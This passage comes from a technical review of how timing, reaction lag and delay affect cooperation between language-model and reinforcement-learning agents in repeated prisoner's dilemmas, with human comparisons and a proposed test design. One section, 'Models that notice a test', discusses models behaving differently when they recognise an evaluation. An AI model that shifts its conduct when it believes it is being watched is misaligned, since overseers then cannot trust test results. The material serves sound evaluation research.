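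If a tester halves the tick without changing γ, the horizon is still 100 ticks but lasts only five seconds. To keep it at ten seconds, two short ticks must discount as much as one long tick did, so the new factor is √γ, or about 0.995. In general, the factor for a tick of length h is e^(−λh), where λ is the discount rate per second. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives this form from the requirement that a given extra delay reduces a reward by the same proportion, no matter how much time has already passed.

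The mistake can reverse a result about cooperation. For example, in a match with the Mix-a payoffs and no fixed end, a partner using grim trigger might need four seconds to respond. An agent that defects would then earn 18 points per second until the partner responds and 4 afterwards, while steady cooperation would earn 10. If w is the share of the agent's total weight that falls after the first four seconds, defecting is worth 18(1 − w) + 4w.

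| Ticks per second | γ per tick | Horizon | w | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 10 seconds | 0.67 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 5 seconds | 0.45 | 11.7 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 10 seconds | 0.67 | 8.6 | 10 |

In the middle row, an agent does better by defecting, although the partner's speed and the payoffs per second haven't changed. A tester who saw cooperation collapse there might conclude that shorter ticks make agents selfish, when the agents had only become more short-sighted.

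Other settings also need adjusting when the tick length changes. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) scales the reward per tick and the learning rate with the length of the tick, as well as adjusting γ. The frequency of random exploration also depends on tick length. An agent that tries a random action on 5 percent of ticks does so every two seconds on average at ten ticks a second, but every second at twenty. Its partner may mistake many of these random actions for defections.

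## Communication delay between language-model agents

Even a fast model will react late if its messages take time to reach the game. Nishimoto and colleagues added delays of 0 to 20 seconds to the continuous dilemma. In each match of 60 simulated seconds, two copies of either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 played each other (newer models have since replaced both). A player earned 5 points per second for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

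The agents acted through a shared server. With a delay of five seconds, if an agent decides to defect at second 10, its defection takes effect at second 15. The server then updates the payoffs and notifies the partner. If the partner retaliates at once, its defection takes effect at second 20. The first agent therefore collects the temptation payoff for five seconds, so the reaction lag is 5/60 of the match, plus up to one tick.

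Every second, each agent received a record of both agents' switches over the past 15 seconds, their current choices and their total earnings. It had to describe its partner's character, predict the results of cooperating and of defecting, and then choose. The prompt included the delay and an instruction to maximise the agent's own reward, but no suggestion to exploit the delay. Both agents had the same assigned personality, with agreeableness and neuroticism set to the maximum and conscientiousness to the minimum.

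### The U-shaped result

Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten matches at each delay and scored only the last 20 seconds of each, to give behaviour time to settle. With both models, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, meaning time in which one agent defected while the other cooperated, rose and then fell as the delay grew, while mutual defection hardly changed.

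Nishimoto and colleagues explain the U-shape by two opposing effects. A longer delay postpones retaliation, which makes defecting more tempting, but it also slows the exchange of retaliation that follows. The agents mostly played something close to tit-for-tat and often returned to cooperating soon after a defection, which the researchers attribute to the agreeable personality. Between two strict tit-for-tat players, a one-second defection at second 20 is returned each time the delay passes. It sets off seven more defections before the match ends if the delay is five seconds, but only one if the delay is 20 seconds.

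In Claude's matches without a communication delay, exploitation and mutual defection came in long unbroken stretches. With a 20-second delay, they were scattered, but the total share of exploitation was similar.

### A simple model of the U-shape

To check their explanation, Nishimoto and colleagues simulated agents that play tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise defect with probability αD, where D is the delay in seconds and α is how much each second of delay raises that probability. With p at 0.8 or 0.9 and α at 0.1 or 0.2, averages over 500 simulated matches largely reproduced the U-shape.

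The model can be worked out by hand for p = 0.9 and α = 0.1, assuming that both agents start by cooperating and that any αD above 1 counts as 1. At delays of 10 seconds or more, an agent then defects unprompted in one choice out of ten and otherwise copies what its partner was doing one delay earlier. Its chance of cooperating therefore falls by a tenth each time the delay passes, from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. With a 20-second delay, this chance has fallen only twice by the last 20 seconds, so the probability that both agents are cooperating is 0.81², or 0.66. With a 10-second delay, the chance has fallen four or five times, and the probability that both are cooperating averages 0.39 over those last 20 seconds.

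The second column of results repeats the calculation for a match of ten minutes, again scored on the last 20 seconds.

| Delay | Mutual cooperation, 60-second match | Mutual cooperation, ten-minute match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 seconds | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 10 seconds | 0.39 | 0 |
| 15 seconds | 0.56 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 0.66 | 0 |

The U-shape disappears in the longer match. Long delays appear to help cooperation in the short match only because the match ends before defection has time to spread.

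The same could be true of the language models. With a 20-second delay, the agents' first choices take effect at second 20 and their first replies at second 40, so the scored window contains only first replies. With a five-second delay, the window begins with their seventh reply. A recovery in cooperation at delays of 15 and 20 seconds may therefore mean only that these pairs had less time for cooperation to break down.

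The 15-second record also complicates the results. At a delay of 20 seconds, an agent's own defection has already dropped out of the record when the partner's retaliation appears, so the agent cannot connect the two. At 5 or 10 seconds, it can see both. Cooperation recovered at exactly the delays that were at least as long as the record. Longer matches with a complete record would remove both problems, especially if the tester plots cooperation against the number of replies exchanged as well as against time.

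### Comparison with the human formula

With these payoffs (x ≈ 16.7 and y ≈ 3.3), Friedman and Oprea's formula for the median human pair gives mutual cooperation rates of 0.71, 0.41, 0.12 and 0 for delays of 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds. With no delay except the one-second tick, it gives 0.94.

The formula predicts that cooperation falls as lag increases. This matches the language models' fall in cooperation between 0 and 10 seconds of delay, but not their recovery at longer delays. A 15-second delay produces the same lag as dividing the minute into four rounds. At that lag, and with only slightly different payoffs, the median pair of students never established cooperation.

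The formula's predictions can't be compared directly with the agents' scores, because the formula covers the whole match and the scores cover only the last third, when people stop cooperating. A human pair that cooperates for 71 percent of the one-minute match stops at about second 42 and would score 12 percent on the last 20 seconds. For those 20 seconds, the formula predicts 82 percent cooperation without a delay, 12 percent with a 5-second delay and zero with any longer delay.

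The formula also assumes that players cooperate until a chosen time, which requires knowing how much time is left. Nishimoto and colleagues list past and present information for their agents but do not mention the time remaining. The one-second tick matters most when the delay is short. If it adds a full second to the five-second delay, the formula's prediction drops from 0.71 to 0.65.

### Did the agents exploit the delay on purpose?

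Nishimoto and colleagues conclude that the agents exploited slow responses without being told to. They quote one agent that, in a match with a five-second delay, reasoned "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience" and then defected.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears. The prompt mentioned the delay, so the agent should have concluded that its partner hadn't been able to answer yet. Instead, it thought the partner was being patient and took advantage of that apparent leniency, which is different from working out that a delay makes defection profitable. Such confusion seems plausible, since *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found a systematic lack of time awareness in language models that negotiate.

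The results with a 20-second delay also don't fit well with deliberate exploitation. A defection that takes effect at second 40 can't be punished before the match ends. Against a cooperating partner, it earns 5 points a second instead of 3, which adds 40 points to the 180 earned by cooperating for the full minute. A calculating agent that knew the length of the match would have defected for the whole scored window. The agents cooperated more in that window than they did at moderate delays, so either they didn't know when the match would end or they weren't calculating in this way.

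Agents playing ordinary tit-for-tat could produce much of the exploitation without intending to. The two agents in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' 30-round match fell out of step even without a delay, and a delay makes this more likely.

Several controls would help to tell intention from habit:

- The tester can vary the delay in the prompt and the actual delay separately. An agent that exploits delay on purpose should defect more as soon as it reads about one, before it has experienced any. A habitual tit-for-tat player should respond only to the actual delay.
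- Two scripted partners can retaliate after the same five seconds, one because of a network delay and the other because it chose to wait, with the prompt giving the reason. An agent that merely takes advantage of leniency has no reason to treat them differently.
- The record can show when each agent decided to switch as well as when the switch took effect. If exploitation then falls, the agents had probably been mistaking late replies for new attacks.

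The agents' reasoning could also show when they decide to defect. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) had a model play 30-round dilemmas against scripted partners and estimated, after each sentence of its reasoning, how likely it was to defect and how confident it was that it had identified the partner's strategy. In one example, the model's probability of defecting surged after it became convinced that its partner always cooperated. The same measurements in a delayed game could test whether defection becomes more likely just after the model works out when retaliation will arrive.

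The experiment also needs controls for the assigned personality and the use of identical partners. Agents with no assigned personality, or a less agreeable one, might not return to cooperation so readily, and the U-shape depends on that return. With ten matches per condition, one unusual pair can move an average by as much as ten percentage points, and nobody seems to have replicated the experiment yet.

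### When one agent is faster than the other

Nishimoto and colleagues begin with the example of robots and a self-driving vehicle negotiating at a crossing, where messages take 1 millisecond between one pair and 50 between another. They propose moving servers to even out such differences, or compensating agents by adjusting their time to speak. In their experiment, both agents always had the same delay. Their simple model makes an agent's temptation to defect depend on its own delay, but the partner's delay determines how long a defector goes unpunished. This mismatch makes no difference when the delays are equal, but it would matter a great deal if they were unequal.

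Friedman and Oprea's comparison of costs extends easily to this case. If a player's own lag is τ and the partner's is τ′, then never defecting first falls short of the best reply by

(x − 10)τ′ + yτ.

With the payoffs above, the shortfall is 0.10 points when both players react in 0.6 seconds. If one of them takes 6 seconds, the shortfall rises to 0.70 points for the fast player and 0.40 for the slow one. One slow player therefore makes cooperation harder for both, and the fast player has the stronger reason to defect first.

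Experiments with people show that being fast isn't always an advantage. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had 20 people play a continuous game, not a prisoner's dilemma, against a machine. Each person moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on the screen as short as possible, and the bar's height depended on both players' actions. The machine kept adjusting its action to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, play settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, the machine immediately made its best reply, which made it easy to lead, and play moved to the outcome that a person would pick if they could move first and count on the machine to follow. That outcome was better for the person than the Nash equilibrium.

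In a later experiment, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine a rule for responding to the person. The machine kept the rule fixed during each trial and adjusted it between trials based on how well it had done. This time, play moved towards the machine's preferred outcome, and the person did worse.

Brown and MacKay (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, using a theoretical model of two competing firms. One firm has a pricing program that reacts faster than its rival can, and the firm can't change the program at will. The rival cares only about its current profit. If it cuts its price, the program quickly undercuts it, so the rival does better by keeping its price high. The faster firm can earn more than its share of what the two would earn by colluding, and customers can be worse off than under collusion. If the firm could change the program at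 will, reacting instantly would only make it a follower, like Chasnov and colleagues' fastest machine. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* documents real online retailers that update prices at different intervals, with the faster ones responding quickly to the slower.

The same tactic works in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a slow agent chooses once every ten seconds and a fast agent can respond after 2.5 seconds. The fast agent commits to defecting for the first 2.5 seconds of each ten-second period and then copying the slow agent's choice. With the payoffs above, the slow agent averages 3.3 points if it defects. If it cooperates, it averages 7.5 and the fast agent averages 11.7. The slow agent should therefore cooperate even if it never looks more than ten seconds ahead, although the fast agent exploits it a quarter of the time. The mutual cooperation rate would look high, at 75 percent,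 and only the agents' separate payoffs would show how unequally they benefit.

There is little direct evidence on language models with unequal speeds. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a deception game in which agents choose between rooms with food and a "death room", the models' median response times ranged from 2.4 to 8.7 seconds. The fastest model typically got 13 turns per game and the slowest got 4, but speed didn't clearly affect the results. Uninformed agents entered the death room in 33 percent of games on the fastest model, 25 percent on the second-fastest, which was the lowest rate, and 39 percent on the slowest.

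Speed mattered far more in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where language models shop for customers. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Even GPT-4.1, in the setting where this bias was weakest, chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent of the time. Fast sellers have an advantage in this market because buyers don't wait to compare offers, not because of retaliation.

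Neither study used a repeated dilemma. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) pairs people with a language model in one, but it varies the messages and the type of partner, not the speed. An experiment could test the effect of delay in a repeated dilemma by giving each of two agents a delay of 1 or 10 seconds, in all four combinations, and telling the agents both delays. If agents exploit delay deliberately, they should defect more against a slow partner, whatever their own delay.

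## Human results that should not be expected of AI agents

Some laboratory findings follow from payoffs and timing, so they limit what any agent that responds to its score can gain. Others depend on how the student participants react, learn, get bored and treat each other. Most results depend on both, and the table separates the two influences.

| Finding in people | Part that follows from payoffs and timing | Part that depends on people |
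|---|---|---|
| Pairs cooperate more when partners react faster | A defector collects the temptation payoff for less time | People notice this and act on it |
| The median pair cooperates for about 90 percent of a continuous match | Never defecting first costs at most (x + y − 10)τ | Reaction speed, trust in strangers and tolerance of small losses |
| Players wait for the best joint outcome when there is no lag | Nobody gains by moving first | People settle on this equilibrium although others exist |
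| Larger groups cooperate less | Each player needs more confidence in every other player | How confident people are, and that they decide independently |
| Free chat restores cooperation in groups of four | An agreement tells members what to expect | People keep promises and feel loyal to the group |

The middle column still doesn't predict what an agent will do. When Calford and Oprea removed the lag, entering the market immediately remained an equilibrium, but people didn't choose it. Everything in the right-hand column needs new evidence.

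### The 90 percent level

The 90 percent figure is a median for students at one university who had already played about a dozen matches. It depends partly on how those students expected strangers to behave. Two agents that expected less cooperation could both defect from the first second, and neither would gain by changing its strategy alone.

Current language models do defect when they meet only once. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested which mechanisms change this. They had six models play four dilemmas in every combination, three times each, and told each model to maximise its own points. They then added one mechanism at a time to the same games. With repetition, the same players met again. With reputation, partners changed every round but could see each other's past choices. With mediation, players could let a published program choose for them. With contracts, players could agree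 on payments that depended on what each of them did.

| Condition | Average score (0 = all defect, 1 = all cooperate) |
|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners also shown | 0.23 |
| Reputation | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation. The average for repetition also combines very different results across games. On the same scale, the models scored 0.89 in a trust game and 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma, where the player who names the lower price earns a bonus, and 0.33 in the three-player public-goods game. These scores measure earnings rather than rates of mutual cooperation, but they show that models that always defect in a single game can cooperate a great deal when it is in their interest, though how much they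 cooperate depends on the game.

A reinforcement-learning agent gets its expectations from its training partners. Tewolde and colleagues note that agents that learn independently tend to end up defecting in one-shot dilemmas. They also cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action, can learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing against themselves. Neither result is a reason to expect a 90 percent cooperation rate.

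### Reaction speed, small losses and boredom

The students' 0.6-second response time reflects how quickly people can see a change and move their hands. An AI agent's lag can be much shorter or much longer, so the tester has to use the agent's own lag in the cost formula.

Students also often passed up small gains. With the Mix-a payoffs, they gave up at most 0.12 points out of 10 by never defecting first. Across all four payoff sets, almost half of the records from the continuous matches show no break from mutual cooperation. A language model has no money at stake, so its tolerance for missing such gains depends on how it treats the instruction to earn points. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In its 20-round prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 5 points each per round and a lone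 defector earned 7. Defecting only in the last round against a cooperating partner added 2 points to the 100 earned by cooperating throughout. When the scripted partner was generous, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the prompt had described the partner as cooperative, but not if it had described the partner as competitive. A single tolerance figure taken from human players would not describe all three models.

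A reinforcement-learning agent can also learn from gains too small for a student to detect. Suppose an agent's score has a standard deviation of about 1 point across matches. After 20 matches, the standard error of its average score is 0.22 points, too large to detect a gain of 0.12. After 10,000 matches, the standard error is 0.01, and the gain is easy to detect. Long training could therefore end cooperation that would have lasted through a whole laboratory session.

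Mutual cooperation broke down three or more times in about 12 percent of the records from Friedman and Oprea's continuous matches. Friedman and Oprea attribute most such behaviour to brief errors or boredom. In the most extreme pattern, which they call roller-coastering, both players kept switching and averaged (10 + x + y)/4 points, 1 to 3 points less than mutual cooperation would have earned them. Two agents that choose at random would earn the same on average, because they would spend equal time in each of the four combinations of choices.

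AI agents can also switch actions at random, because reinforcement-learning agents explore and language models usually sample their words with some randomness. Tewolde and colleagues let models submit probabilities instead of a single action, and GPT-4o sometimes randomised to "stay unpredictable" even after working out that one action was better. Testers should turn exploration off, or at least measure how much switching it causes, before they look for a strategy in an agent's brief defections.

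### Learning and loyalty

Students changed their behaviour over some twenty matches, and in games played in rounds, experienced players gradually defected earlier. A language model with fixed weights plays its twentieth match the same way as its first, unless the tester puts the earlier matches into its prompt. Adding them may itself change how the model plays. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall weakens models' intention to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found no clear effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they showed models the last two, three or four rounds, but those histories are far shorter than a record of twenty matches.

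A population of fixed models can still change if users switch to the ones that earn more. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated this, the average score under repetition rose from 0.59 to 0.99. In people, a rise like that would look like learning, but here it happened because less successful models became rarer, not because any model learned.

A reinforcement-learning agent may play millions of matches before the tester stops its training, and no point in that process corresponds to a student's thirteenth match. This is another reason to record cooperation throughout training.

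Loyalty is harder to separate from self-interest. In the chat experiment by Oprea and colleagues, some students praised their group as a good team, and two groups contributed everything in the final round. Language models can benefit from messages without feeling loyalty. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that reasoning models never cooperated without communication but coordinated perfectly when they could exchange non-binding messages. In the study's ten-round games, cooperation commonly collapsed in the last round. One agent's stated reason for keeping its tokens was that there were no further opportunities for cooperation or punishment.

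An agreement that depends on future benefits should break down in the last round, when none remain, but one based on loyalty should hold. A message initially means nothing to a reinforcement-learning agent, and it gains meaning during training only if sending it or acting on it increases the agent's reward.

### Similar averages, different behaviour

Even when a group of models reproduces a human average, its members may behave quite differently from people. The most direct evidence is *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which repeated a large human experiment with language models. In each round, agents played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network, choosing one action for all of them. One network was a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with between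 2 and 16 neighbours. In the control condition, the neighbours changed every round.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models on the grid. The models' cooperation levels differed widely, and the researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average was closest to the human average. In the table, spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points.

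| Network | People: average cooperation | People: spread | Llama 4: average cooperation | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both people and models. But individual models differed much less from one another than people did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. Varying the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, didn't increase these differences on the grid.

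The models also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People's willingness to cooperate rose roughly in proportion to the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, though the pattern depended on whether they themselves had just cooperated or defected. The models usually reacted more steeply to that share. On the fixed grid, their response after defecting went in the opposite direction from people's. After cooperating on that grid, their probability of cooperating again typically differed from people's by 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players narrowed the gap to 26 points.

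Because the researchers selected the model for its average, the similar averages are weak evidence of human-like behaviour. The different rules are stronger evidence against it, since even the best match out of nine models did not follow the same rules as people. In continuous time, two agents might likewise match the students' 90 percent cooperation because they never defect, but then fail to repair a breakdown, which the students did in 85 percent of cases.

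### Whether reasoning models cooperate less

Several studies from 2025 found that models that reason before answering cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning from four companies. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the numbers of cooperative choices out of 100 were:

| Model without reasoning | Cooperative choices | Reasoning counterpart | Cooperative choices |
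|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 |

Reasoning greatly reduced cooperation in the OpenAI and Google models but hardly changed it in Claude, and DeepSeek's model defected even without reasoning. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through a one-shot public-goods game in steps. It cooperated 96 percent of the time with one step and 33 percent with fifteen. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in public-goods games.

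In a one-shot dilemma, though, defecting earns more whatever the others do, so these models may simply have become better at following their incentives. In Li and Shirado's repeated games, groups of four o1 agents cooperated only about 20 percent of the time over ten rounds and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. These results don't settle the question, because the researchers tried to avoid end-of-game effects by telling the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat.

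Newer results make reasoning look less important. In Tewolde and colleagues' single games, recent models defected whether or not they reasoned. In the 20-round game that de Melo and colleagues used, three reasoning models cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time, while three older models without reasoning did so between 43 and 57 percent of the time. The reasoning models cooperated 91 percent of the time with a generous partner and 18 percent with an exploitative one. The 91 percent is close to the students' figure only by coincidence, because it measures one player's choices against a program designed to reward cooperation.

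De Melo and colleagues also ran a control, the harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The reasoning models cooperated every time, but the older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner. At least some of the older models' behaviour in the dilemma therefore didn't depend on the payoffs.

The two groups of models differ in size and training as well as reasoning, and de Melo and colleagues asked only the newer group to explain every choice in the main runs. With their thinking reduced, the newer models still did better in the harmony game than the older ones. Overall, the evidence suggests that newer models follow the payoffs more closely, which lowers cooperation in single games and can support it in repeated ones. In an environment that keeps running while a model thinks, more reasoning also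 lengthens the lag before it acts. In Li and Shirado's tests, o1 took an average of 25.89 seconds to answer, compared with 1.85 seconds for GPT-4o. A tester who wants to know whether reasoning changes a model's choices has to keep the lag the same with and without reasoning.

### Games the models have read about

Friedman and Oprea's students had not played the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory before, but a language model has probably read thousands of descriptions of the game, some with advice on how to play.

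Researchers try to hide the game by renaming its actions. Tewolde and colleagues gave them anonymous tags, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called them green and brown, and de Melo and colleagues presented them as two projects, Green and Blue. But new names aren't enough to hide the game. In de Melo and colleagues' transcripts, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all explained their choices by referring to tit-for-tat, so they evidently connected the projects with the literature on repeated games.

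How much this knowledge changes behaviour is less clear. It may have helped Tewolde and colleagues' models in the prisoner's dilemma, but familiarity alone doesn't explain the scores. Under repetition, the models scored even higher in the trust game, which the researchers believe nobody had tried on AI agents in that form before.

A model may also recognize the game from the numbers in the payoff table. Subtracting 2 from each of De Melo and colleagues' payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 gives 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payoffs in Axelrod's tournaments. A player who responds only to relative gains and losses should play both versions the same way. If a model cooperates much more with Axelrod's numbers, it is probably reproducing advice about them from its training text. Reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch have no such text to draw on, but their behavior can depend just as much on the particular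 payoffs and partners in their training.

### Copies that choose alike

Unlike two students in a laboratory, two agents may be copies of the same model, and their choices may match for that reason alone. Suppose each agent cooperates 70 percent of the time. If they choose independently, both cooperate 49 percent of the time. If they always make the same choice, both cooperate 70 percent of the time, although neither agent is more cooperative. Testers can detect such matching by comparing the mutual cooperation rate with the product of the two agents' separate cooperation rates.

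Following the same rule doesn't always help two agents cooperate. If two copies play tit-for-tat and only one starts by cooperating, they never both cooperate at the same time. Half of Friedman and Oprea's matches started with one player cooperating and the other defecting.

A model may also cooperate because it knows that its partner is similar. Suppose each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner earns 0. Suppose also that if one player changes its choice, the partner makes the same change with probability b. Switching from mutual defection to cooperation then earns 2b on average instead of 1, and switching from mutual cooperation to defection earns 3 − 2b instead of 2. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases when b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's,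 and a player who considers only what its choice causes will defect even against an exact copy.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0 to 100 percent, before a single prisoner's dilemma. They collected ten answers at each level. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, and most of the change had occurred by 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity but never at 100 percent. Similarity increased cooperation much less when there were more than two players.

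The models often relied on the similarity score even when it was uninformative. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't predict how a partner will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored the score, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent. A test with copies should therefore record whether the agents were told they are copies, since being told may matter more than sharing weights.

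The comparison group should include different models and, for reinforcement learning, agents from separate training runs, because agents that trained together may have habits that work only with each other. A tester can measure similarity directly, as Willis and colleagues did, by calculating the average difference between the responses of the models' programs to the same histories.

### Models that notice a test

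The students also knew they were in an experiment, but they were anonymous and kept the money they earned. A model can't exchange its points for money, and its developers may use the results to decide how to train or release it. A model that recognises a test might cooperate because it expects its developers to approve. Or it might treat the match as a textbook exercise and give the standard answer, defection.

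There is little direct evidence on how this affects repeated dilemmas. The closest comes from a control condition in which Kundu and colleagues told the models that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated even though they had learned nothing about their partner. They may have taken the mention of similarity as a hint about what the tester wanted, or as a sign that the partner was similar. Kundu and colleagues also warn that publishing such manipulations may make later tests less valid, because future models could become familiar with them.

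Testers can vary how much a task looks like a test while keeping the payoffs the same. One version might be a labelled game with points. Another might use a situation like the one Willis and colleagues describe, in which many AI assistants share an online service that slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. Adding a sentence that calls the task an evaluation would show how much a model's behaviour depends on believing it is being tested. A model's written reasoning may mention a test, but the absence of any mention proves little, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its choice.

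### Imitation and response to incentives

Language models learned from human writing, so they may reproduce human patterns without the human causes. For example, a model that can't get tired of a match could still imitate a player who does. The early decline in cooperation in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' networks resembles the human pattern. Like people, the older models in De Melo and colleagues' study cooperated more when pictures showed the partner with a friendly pattern of emotions. The response to meaningless similarity also has a human parallel. Kundu and colleagues cite research finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

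This is a good reason to test for human patterns, but not to assume they will appear. In the newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested, the partner's emotions no longer had a significant overall effect, and the partner's choices mattered most. Imitation may therefore weaken as models improve, at least where the payoffs clearly favor a different choice.

To tell imitation from a response to incentives, a tester needs situations where the two lead to different behaviour, such as the harmony game or the end of a continuous match. Suppose a scripted partner cooperates until the agent defects and then retaliates after a fixed lag, and the agent knows both the lag and the length of the match. The most profitable time to defect is exactly one lag before the end, because retaliation would then come too late. An agent that responds to incentives should therefore defect one second before the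 end if the lag is one second, and ten seconds before the end if the lag is ten. An agent that imitates Friedman and Oprea's students would defect two or three seconds before the end in both cases.

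## Designing a test of cooperation over time

A single test can combine these lessons. It uses Friedman and Oprea's Mix-a payoffs because people have played that game in a single round, in continuous time and at six speeds in between. Each player earns 10 points per minute when both cooperate and 4 (y) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector earns 18 (x) and the cooperator earns 0. A standard match lasts 60 simulated seconds, so the total at stake stays the same however often the agents choose.

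### Five lags

The core of the test has five cells, or experimental conditions, that differ only in the reaction lag.

| Rounds in the minute | Lag | What the comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| 60, with replies before points count | 0 | – |
| 60 | 1/60 | Whether even a very short lag matters |
| 15 | 1/15 | How quickly cooperation falls as the lag grows |
| 8 | 1/8 | Whether it keeps falling |
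| 1 | 1 | Whether any chance to respond matters |

The simulator waits for both agents in every round, so a slow model has the same lag as a fast one. In the zero-lag cell, it also accepts replies before adding any points, much as the freeze in Calford and Oprea's market game lets players respond. Friedman and Oprea's data include no comparable cell.

The main comparison is between 60 rounds and eight, where the students' cooperation differed considerably. The prompt should give the payoffs as 10, 18, 4 and 0 points per minute in every condition. If it gave points per round instead, the temptation payoff would be 2.25 with eight rounds and 0.3 with 60, and the size of the numbers could affect the agents' choices. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round dilemma by constants from 0.01 to 1,000.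 This leaves the incentives unchanged, yet Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37 to 45 percent. The largest shifts came at the low end of the scale, where many of the payoffs were fractions.

More rounds also give an agent more chances to defect by accident. If it defects by accident in 1 percent of its choices, it will do so at least once in 45 percent of 60-round matches but in 8 percent of eight-round ones. A tester can measure this error rate in a version of the game where cooperating always yields a higher payoff than defecting.

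For reinforcement-learning agents, the tester also has to choose which matches to train on. The tester can train a separate agent at each lag to see what agents learn at that lag. Alternatively, training one agent at all five lags, with the lag as one of its inputs, shows whether it can adjust from one match to the next, as the students did in the follow-up sessions. In both cases, the discount factor per simulated second should stay the same.

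### One change at a time

The next cells each add one feature to the basic game. The tester runs all but the last cell with both 60 and eight rounds, to see whether the feature changes the effect of speed.

| Change | Setting | What it identifies, compared with the basic game |
|---|---|---|
| Random ending | The match stops after each round with probability 1/60 or 1/8, for an average of 60 seconds | The effect of not knowing the end |
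| Four agents | A cooperator earns 10c and a defector 18c + 4(1 − c), where c is the share of the others who cooperate | The effect of group size with the main payoffs constant |
| Graded choice | Any level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | Whether a range of choices makes cooperation harder to establish |
| Noisy reports | Each agent gets a private report on its partner's choice, wrong 10 percent of the time | Tolerance of possible errors |
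| Fixed signals | One of five signals at 0, 15, 30 and 45 seconds | The effect of limited communication |
| Free text | A short message at the same four times | The effect of being able to make explicit agreements |
| Running clock | 60 rounds, and the simulator doesn't wait | How much cooperation late replies cost |

In the graded game, an agent at level a with a partner at level b earns

10ab + 18(1 − a)b + 4(1 − a)(1 − b).

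Two agents that both choose one half therefore earn 8 points a minute, the average of the four basic payoffs.

The noisy game needs two precautions. First, the tester must hide the agents' earnings during the match, because they would reveal the partner's choices. Second, the tester should add a third noisy cell, with 60 rounds and an error rate of 28 percent, because an agent gets more than seven reports with 60 rounds in the time that it gets one with eight. The majority of seven reports at that error rate is wrong about 10 percent of the time, so an agent in this cell learns roughly as much per second as it does with eight rounds.

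That makes 19 cells. They can't show how the features combine, for example whether free text helps groups of four more than pairs. Testing that requires additional cells with both features.

### Different wordings of the same game

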